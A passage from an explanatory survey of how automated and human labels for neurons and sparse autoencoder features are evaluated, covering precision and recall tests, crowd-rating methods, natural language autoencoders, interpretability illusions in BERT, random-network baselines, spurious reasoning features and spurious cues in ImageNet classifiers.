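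The team then checked 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the team put each one in a sentence to see whether the neuron responded. The team also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label. More than 95% of the test sentences were valid in a manual check, and the team removed the mistakes and ambiguous cases.

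Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, where 1 is a perfect label. Labels assigned to neurons at random scored 0. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Another, labeled as responding to four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not 2003, and also to something in a sentence about revamping a website. Within this group, simulation scores had little correlation with F1 (−0.1), but they all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

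Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. This may have lowered recall, because GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations and weak ones may have other causes. It can't explain the low precision, because over a third of the words that fitted a label produced no activation, and a stricter threshold would have lowered precision further.

The intervention test checked whether neurons carry the information their labels describe. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. The researchers can run the same sentence but give some neurons the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the output should change to 2001. The researchers ran similar tests on unit conversion, number comparison, verb tense and capital cities. They ranked neurons by how well their GPT-4 labels matched the relevant concept, changed the top-ranked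 ones and counted how often the output changed as expected.

Neurons chosen this way mostly had no more effect than random ones. Neurons with number labels had more effect, but far less than neurons the team picked because their activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons picked by activation produced 80% of the total effect. Choosing neurons by label therefore missed some with larger effects. However, the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so even a perfect label for one neuron might fail an intervention test.

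Some labels were also too vague to test reliably. More than 30% of the labels in the full set contained the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation has to be. Others named a general concept and then a narrower one. From the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", for example, a reader can't tell whether the neuron responds to question marks. Testers have to decide such questions before scoring a label, and they may decide differently.

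These figures come from early labels for an old model's neurons, many of which are probably polysemantic. Current pipelines use much stronger language models and often label autoencoder features, so the error rates may be lower now. But Bricken and colleagues also tested labels for their autoencoder features on a mix of strongly activating and random text, so their test has the weakness that Huang and colleagues described.

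### Which scores fall when a label is wrong

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into a common mathematical form. Perhaps the most common method was to show crowd workers the images that most activated a neuron and ask whether the label described them. In the common form, this method measures recall. The workers saw no images on which the neuron was inactive, so their answers could not show that a label was too broad.

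The researchers then tested whether the scores were reliable. For each neuron, they took a known or best-fitting label and a list of the inputs that fitted it. In one test they randomly removed half of the inputs, as if the label were too narrow. In another they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They ran these tests on image and language models, and separately on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

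The table shows how often each score decreased for real neurons. The last column comes from another experiment, on neurons whose function the researchers already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. It shows how consistently the score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random ranking gives about 0.

| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad | Ranking of correct labels |
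|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Correlation did best in the ranking experiment, but only with an unbiased sample of inputs. When half the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations, it ranked labels no better than recall did. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with excellent simulation scores did so poorly in Huang's test.

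Most of the failures involved rare concepts. In the simulations, when a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall clearly fell if the label was too broad. For rarer neurons, the change in accuracy and several other scores shrank towards zero. Autoencoder features are designed to be inactive on most inputs, so choosing a suitable score matters most for them.

Real labels go wrong by naming a wider category, such as "dogs" instead of "Dalmatians", rather than by adding random images. The researchers repeated the test with real wider categories and got essentially the same results.

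Generated images have the opposite bias from top exemplars. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) feed a label to an image generator and check whether a neuron responds more strongly to the resulting pictures than to ordinary photographs. They tested this on output neurons of ResNet18, an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known category. The generated picture produced the stronger response in 98% of comparisons when the label was correct and in 47% when it was random.

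For the Dalmatian feature, pictures generated from the label "dogs" would include many breeds, so most would not activate the feature and the label would score badly. But pictures generated from "Dalmatian puppies" would all activate it, so that label would score as well as "Dalmatians" even though it is too narrow. In Oikarinen's test, scores from the type of comparison that Kopf and colleagues use fell for only 53% of neurons when the label became too narrow.

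### Crowd ratings beyond the top images

People can also judge labels over the whole activation range, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimate that having people rate 50,000 images against one label for one neuron would cost about 600 dollars. They made this affordable by choosing the images more carefully and combining the ratings better.

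A random sample of photographs wastes most of the raters' time, since few of them will show a Dalmatian. The researchers instead used the image-and-text model SigLIP to guess which images fit the label. They then favoured images that were likely to affect the correlation most. If $p$ is the uniform distribution over images and $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is the one based on SigLIP's guesses, they drew images from

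$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Weighting each image by $p(x)/q(x)$ corrected for the uneven sampling. An image ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counted a tenth as much. Part of the sampling was uniform, which gave every image some chance of selection, so SigLIP's mistakes made the estimate noisier without biasing it. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

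Raters also make mistakes. The researchers put the error rate at 23% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which is a serious problem for rare concepts because wrong yeses can far outnumber correct ones. If 1,000 of 50,000 photographs show dogs and one rater judges them all, we would expect the rater to say yes to 770 photographs with dogs and 11,270 without. Taking the majority of three independent raters still leaves an error rate of about 13%.

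The new method uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a photograph fits the label. In one version, the researchers assume a 5% chance before they see any ratings. If two of three raters then say yes, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 \;+\; 0.95 \times 0.77 \times 0.23^2} \approx 0.15$$

A majority vote would have counted this photograph as a definite yes, but even three yeses out of three raise the probability only to about 0.66. Another version replaces the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate. Combining ratings this way cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques made the evaluation roughly 40 times cheaper, so a study that would have cost about $90,000 cost $2,160.

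That study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Three people rated each of 180 images for every neuron and label. The researchers had chosen the five methods from a larger group by running an automated version of the test, with SigLIP in place of the raters. The table shows the average correlation between labels and activations:

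| Labelling method | ResNet-50, automated | ViT-B/16, automated | Both networks, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.113 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| NetDissect | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested |

Linear Explanations ranked first. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 times "dog" plus 1.5 times "cat", though in this comparison it could use only one concept per neuron. The researchers think it ranked first because it was the only tested method designed to explain the whole activation range. MAIA and DnD use large language models and can write much more detailed labels, but they focus on the strongest activations. Their labels were often too specific and varied more in quality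 from neuron to neuron.

The ranking may be biased. Two of the researchers had developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. The team also used SigLIP to help write the Linear Explanations labels, choose the images and combine the ratings, so its errors could favour that method. When the team combined the ratings without SigLIP's guesses, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

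The low scores probably matter more than the ranking of the methods. The best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, below the 0.31 for the "dogs" label in the Dalmatian example. Polysemantic neurons must account for some of the low scores. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, responded to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept covers well. Some ViT-B/16 neurons were much easier to label, including one for mountain goats whose label had a correlation above 0.5. The exact values are uncertain because agreement among raters was low.

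### How the choice of exemplars changes the label

A labeller who sees only the top exemplars may have no way to choose the right label. Consider a second feature with activation 1 on the 100 Dalmatians, 0.5 on the other 900 dogs and 0 on everything else. It can have the same nine top-activating exemplars as the Dalmatian feature, but the correlations of the two obvious labels are very different:

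| Label | Feature for Dalmatians only | Feature for all dogs, stronger on Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dogs | 0.31 | 0.96 |

Sampling from the middle of the range solves the problem for the second feature, because the labeller will see poodles and terriers with activations of 0.5. The Dalmatian feature has no examples in the middle of the range, so the labeller needs to see near misses instead, in this case other dogs.

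A weighted label of half "dogs" and half "Dalmatians" matches the second feature exactly, which neither word does alone. Longer labels also raised the automated scores of Linear Explanations from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 for ViT-B/16. With these labels, a reader must interpret an average of 4.7 weighted concepts per label for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for ViT-B/16.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) reports that labels based on the most extreme activations are good enough for many purposes but miss valuable information about a network's behaviour. But Paulo and colleagues found that a language model could miss a clear pattern, such as food and leftovers, when given examples from the whole range of activations. A sensible compromise is to write several candidate labels from different samples and keep the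 one with the highest correlation on new inputs.

### Labels based on a feature's effect

A label that predicts a feature's activations perfectly may still not explain what the feature does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a feature's role depends both on which inputs activate it and on how its activation affects the output. When they strengthened features and examined the resulting text, they found that standard labels, which are based only on inputs, often failed to describe the effect.

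Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead write labels from the tokens that a feature makes more likely. One way to find these tokens is to strengthen the feature and compare the model's predictions before and after. Another is to apply the model's final step, which turns internal activations into scores for each possible next token, directly to the feature's direction. Neither method requires searching a large dataset for activating inputs. They found that these labels described the feature's effects on the output better than standard labels did, and that combining these tokens with activating inputs gave the best results on both kinds of test.

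A label that does well in a detection test may not help an overseer who wants to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a feature activates on questions about medicine and makes the model recommend seeing a doctor. The label "medical questions" would do well in the test, but an overseer who wanted to stop the recommendations might never find the feature. The label "recommends seeing a doctor" would help them find it, but could fail the test because many of the activating passages contain no such advice.

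### Descriptions written from activations

Natural language autoencoders don't need exemplars to describe a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token as a vector $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. The researchers trained both to minimise the average error

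$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. During training, the verbaliser writes several texts for the same vector and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

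Here $\bar h$ is the average vector. The reconstructor would score 0 by always guessing the average and 1 by reproducing the vector perfectly. Before this training, the researchers taught the verbaliser to summarise the text the model had read so far, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the text contains information about the vector, but not that its statements are true. The formula also doesn't require the text to make sense to people. The researchers kept it readable by starting from the summaries and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from them. The verbaliser still makes things up. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, it may mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Such errors are usually close to the topic. A claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in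 the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also ran an intervention test in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme that began with a man grabbing a carrot. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to replace the rabbit with a mouse, changing related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, but it is direct evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

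Descriptions can also provide leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

Neuronpedia has also tried to get feature labels from a verbaliser by giving it a feature's direction in place of an activation vector. The results look reasonable, but the verbaliser was trained only on complete activation vectors, so it may not be able to interpret a single direction.

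### Forty Gemma features

A forum post from 2026 describes a small test of another way to use these texts, on 40 autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 3 27B. The author took the five passages that activated each feature most and had a verbaliser describe the model's state at the token in each passage where the feature was most active. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one label from the five descriptions and, for comparison, another from the passages themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored both kinds of label by detection and fuzzing, using the passages ranked sixth to fifteenth as the activating examples.

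Both kinds of label scored close to chance. A third test used a program to check whether each label was closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages. On average the labels were barely closer to the activating passages, and for about 40% of features they were further away.

For example, one feature's three strongest passages are about selling things on Redbubble, a website that prints customers' designs on products. The label from the passages was about Redbubble, and the label from the descriptions was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The broader label also fits the fourth passage, which seems to come from a shop that sells honey. But neither label would help anyone predict the seventh passage, which is a software release note, or the eighth, which is about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

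The test used the top five passages to write labels and the next ten to score them, a division the author came to doubt. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using different data for the two steps, because otherwise a label can score well just by fitting the examples it came from. But when the passages are divided by rank, a label might describe the strongest ones correctly and still fail on the next ten. Assigning the 15 passages to the two steps at random would avoid this.

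The author also suspected that the scoring might be faulty. A simple check would be to score correct labels for a few features with an obvious meaning, such as one that responds only to a particular word. If those labels also scored close to chance, the problem would be the scoring rather than the labels.

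## Cases in which examples pointed to the wrong concept

The example of nine dogs on grass was invented, but researchers have documented similar mistakes in real networks. These mistakes had different causes, and a written label would have helped in only some cases. In one well-known set of cases, the examples were accurate and the error was in the network.

### One neuron in three collections of text

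BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer, then repeated the search with different collections of text.

On 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. Its strongest examples included questions about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, its strongest examples were sentences that began with a date, such as one about Everton football club's plans for a stadium. Another was about a recording contract for the band Queen, which a researcher who already believed the song interpretation could have counted as support. On 198,085 sentences from novels, the strongest examples included characters taking a document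 from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth collection, also from Wikipedia, and asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were random.

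| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random direction for anything, yet the sentences that activated random directions most strongly showed a pattern as often as those that activated neurons most strongly. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that BERT uses the direction to represent that pattern.

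Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to differ in kind between collections. Merging the collections wouldn't necessarily solve this. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten strongest activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection would outrank all ten from the other, and a merged display would show only the pattern from the higher-ranking collection.

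Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to be a cluster of similar ones, even if the direction itself does not correspond to what they share. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, where 1 is a perfect match) than when they had not (0.010). The difference was significant overall but not in two of the four collections, and both overlaps were small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

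Some sentences also have unusual activations in many directions at once. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest examples for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, but removing these questions did not eliminate the misleading patterns.

The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40 sets.

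These results do not rule out that BERT's neurons carry some stable information. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of these relationships were real within one kind of text but did not carry over to the others.

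A label based on one collection would have repeated the mistake. The label "Questions about the meaning of songs" fits neuron 221's strongest Quora examples and might do well in a test on other Quora questions, but a test on the Wikipedia passages could refute it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets, as they did. This can expose a false pattern, but a pattern that holds in four datasets could still fail in a fifth. They also studied neurons and random directions, not sparse autoencoder features, whose meanings may vary less between datasets.

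### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

Random directions in BERT are still directions in a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the networks themselves. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

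- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a version with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average and spread
- a version with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output
- a control in which a token received a new random vector each time it appeared

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

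The control suggests why random networks do so well. As long as "Stark" always enters the network as the same vector, even random weights will produce recognisable activations for it, and an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Stark". The mathematics is simple for a single layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose an input $x$ combines a few active features from a large set, so that $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

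$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, so the same few features are active. Experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random layers may even make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real language models.

Their examples from the random networks also give a direct comparison of exemplars and labels:

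| What the top examples had in common | What the label described |
|---|---|
| "trainers", including sports shoes and medical simulators | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations for standards or technologies |
| "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark | People or entities that own something or have authority over it |
| "lat", as in latimes, Dovlatov and "superlativeness" | Nouns and adjectives in various contexts |

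In these cases the labels were worse than the examples. Anyone who saw the passages with the active tokens marked would notice the repeated string of letters, whereas the labels suggest that an untrained network represents authority or occupation. But readers could not tell from either format whether a feature resulted from training.

The researchers tried a measure that partly can. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

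$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as features began to respond to ideas that many words can express, but stayed low in randomised models. Features of randomised models also tended to get worse label scores as their entropy rose, while some features of trained models had both high entropy and high scores. A good label score is therefore better evidence of learning when the feature responds to many different words.

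The other remedy is to report scores for a random baseline alongside the real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with several autoencoder designs and found that random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. These results show that coherent examples and a high average label score are too easy to obtain to count as strong evidence of learning, though they don't show that the features of real models are meaningless.

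### Reasoning features that respond to phrases

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To find features that represent reasoning, several research groups compared activations on this text with activations on other text. This method can mislead because written reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". If a feature responds to "wait", its top examples in a collection of worked solutions will all be passages of reasoning, and a viewer may take reasoning to be the concept when it is only a spurious shared attribute, like the grass in the photographs of dogs.

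Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in six models. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They measured the separation as

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where the numerator is the difference in average activation and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups.

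They then took web text without reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that activated the feature most. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the beginning, spread them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens along with the words that often preceded them. A feature that tracks reasoning should barely respond to these changes. The table adds up the results for the study's 14 main combinations, using the same measure $d$ to compare each text with and without the insertion.

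| Effect of inserting the tokens | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. That range probably overstates the problem, because the researchers classified each feature by the type of insertion with the strongest effect, and a feature could respond slightly to "wait" and still depend mostly on something else. The large effects are harder to dismiss for this reason.

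Next, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 of the features with a negligible effect. Gemini first described what the feature might detect. It then wrote text that matched this description but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the feature's top examples, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced at least half of the feature's maximum activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5%. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

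None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given", even in text without reasoning, and did not activate when a paraphrase removed those phrases.

This test is demanding, since a persistent search may find a few exceptions to almost any feature, and Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict. Running the same procedure on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often it rejects those too. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning. Their results are evidence against the claim that a single feature tracks reasoning, but not against the idea that the model reasons.

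They also offer an explanation for why autoencoders might favour the phrases. Suppose a model's activations during reasoning have two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning, spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. An autoencoder with a penalty $\lambda$ on total feature strength shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that are smaller than that. The cue has a single large coordinate, which becomes $a - \lambda/2$. The rest has many small ones, and the expected amount that survives, measured as a sum of squares, is at most

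$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 other directions, the cue and the part spread over the other directions start out equally large. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, so at most about 1.4% of their part remains. The calculation assumes that the autoencoder already has all the right directions, and real reasoning is unlikely to be spread so evenly, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

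A short label such as "reasoning" would probably have made this mistake worse, because it leaves out the word "wait". Examples with the active tokens marked would at least show "wait" highlighted in every passage. But for a feature that activates on "We are given", the examples leave it unclear whether the phrase or the problem-solving around it matters. Stating the hypothesis in words helped here because it specified what Gemini should keep and what it should change in the counterexamples.

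In a small experiment, the researchers strengthened three of the candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, depending on the feature. Strengthening a real reasoning feature wouldn't necessarily improve accuracy, so these results are weak evidence for or against the candidates being reasoning features.

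### Features that miss inputs like their own examples

Even if every example fits a concept, the feature may respond to only some of the inputs that fit that concept. If a feature's examples are all harmful requests, an overseer might want to use the feature as an alarm, but can't tell from the examples how many harmful requests it misses.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

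Most features did well, but some with excellent labels did not. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. If the alarm for harmful requests were one of those 23, it would miss at least 80% of requests that resembled its examples.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, annotators compared 102 texts with features' real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They also rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related. At least one annotator was an author, but the blinding makes bias less of a concern. So the features had failed to activate on texts that people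 could barely tell apart from the ones that did activate them.

These exceptions made up only 6% of the well-labelled features, but the researchers excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. For autoencoders of this size, that removed 79% of features. Sensitivity could be lower among the excluded features, which would include those that depend on a long context.

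Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and the same trend appeared in seven different designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead. The mathematics feature's top examples would all be mathematical, so a reader could not tell from them that it misses some algebra passages.

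A label would not have prevented this mistake and could have encouraged it. In early trials, when Tian and colleagues also gave the language model an automatically written label, the texts it produced were less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general. The label "Mathematics" explicitly covers the whole subject, whereas people viewing a set of examples have to judge the scope themselves. Both labels and examples would be more useful with the sensitivity score beside them, because label scores predicted sensitivity poorly (a correlation of 0.24).

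### When the examples are right and the network is wrong

In the reasoning study, the examples shared something that did not activate the feature. In research on image classifiers, "spurious" usually describes a cue that the network does use but that isn't part of the object. For example, a classifier might recognise drakes partly by the water around them. A feature that responds to the water then works as its examples suggest, and the problem is that the classifier relies on it.

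In the nine photographs of dogs on grass, the grass may be irrelevant to the feature, or the classifier may use it to recognise dogs. Covering the grass would show whether the activation falls and whether the classifier still recognises the dog.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used exemplars to search for such cues. They call a visual attribute "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, like fingers in photographs of plasters. They took features from the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because people tend to find such networks' features easier to recognise. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five with the highest products.

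This gave 1,160 class-feature pairs from 232 ImageNet classes. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. They saw the five images of the class that activated the feature most, heatmaps of the active region, and copies of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They also saw a definition and photographs of the class. Each worker judged whether the highlighted area showed part of the main object, a separate object or background, and the majority answer became the verdict.

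The workers judged 160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five features were spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. The same feature could be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that seemed to respond to mountains was core for volcanoes and spurious for marmots.

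Because five images are a small sample, the researchers checked whether the pattern held further down the ranking. In the first study, workers compared the five strongest and five weakest of the top 65 images in a class, and agreed that the heatmaps showed the same thing for 152 of the 160 spurious pairs. The follow-up study extended the check to the top 260 images, about a fifth of each class. The share that passed was 96% for core features and 87% for spurious ones. The top five images were therefore a good guide to the feature much further down the ranking, though less reliable for spurious cues, which matter most in an audit. Both checks stayed within one class, so they do not show how the feature behaves on other images.

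To see whether other classifiers used these cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions. For an image $x$, random noise $z$ and a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes 95.4% of the time. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on core regions, such as the head, lowered it by 4.6 points at most. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did.

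Here the photographs showed the water, which a label might have left out, and the heatmaps drew attention to it. A person or program labeling five photographs of drakes on water may well write "drake", because the water looks like background, and an auditor who read that label would see nothing wrong. A careful label such as "water around a duck" would be even better than the photographs, since an auditor could compare it with the name of the class at a glance.

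The photographs alone did not always show which concept a feature responded to. In one display, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the copy altered to strengthen the feature showed that the feature responded to the wires. Without that copy, the workers could have mistaken a spurious cue for a core one.

### Opposite verdicts on nearly identical displays

The workers' verdicts were also less consistent than the totals suggest. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked at the class "groom", where four of the five features had almost the same top images and similar heatmaps, but the workers had judged three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were 3 to 2, and the other was 4 to 1.

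Such results are to be expected when a display is ambiguous. If each worker has a 60% chance of voting "spurious", a majority of five will vote that way 68% of the time, and four such displays will all receive the same verdict only about 23% of the time. A written label would help if the workers disagreed about what the feature responded to, since the same label could be used for all four displays. It would help less if they disagreed about the question itself, such as whether a groom's suit counts as part of a groom.

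Among other changes to the procedure, Neuhaus and colleagues replaced single neurons with the principal components of each class, which are perpendicular directions that capture the main ways its images vary. The examples differ more from one component to the next, so a reviewer who inspects five components is less likely to see the same thing in all of them. For hummingbirds, the original method's top five neurons had similar examples, and none of them showed the bird feeder, a cue that the new method found.

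One researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked only those 337, and the researchers kept the 322 on which both agreed. This reduces false alarms but could not recover any spurious components that the first person had missed.

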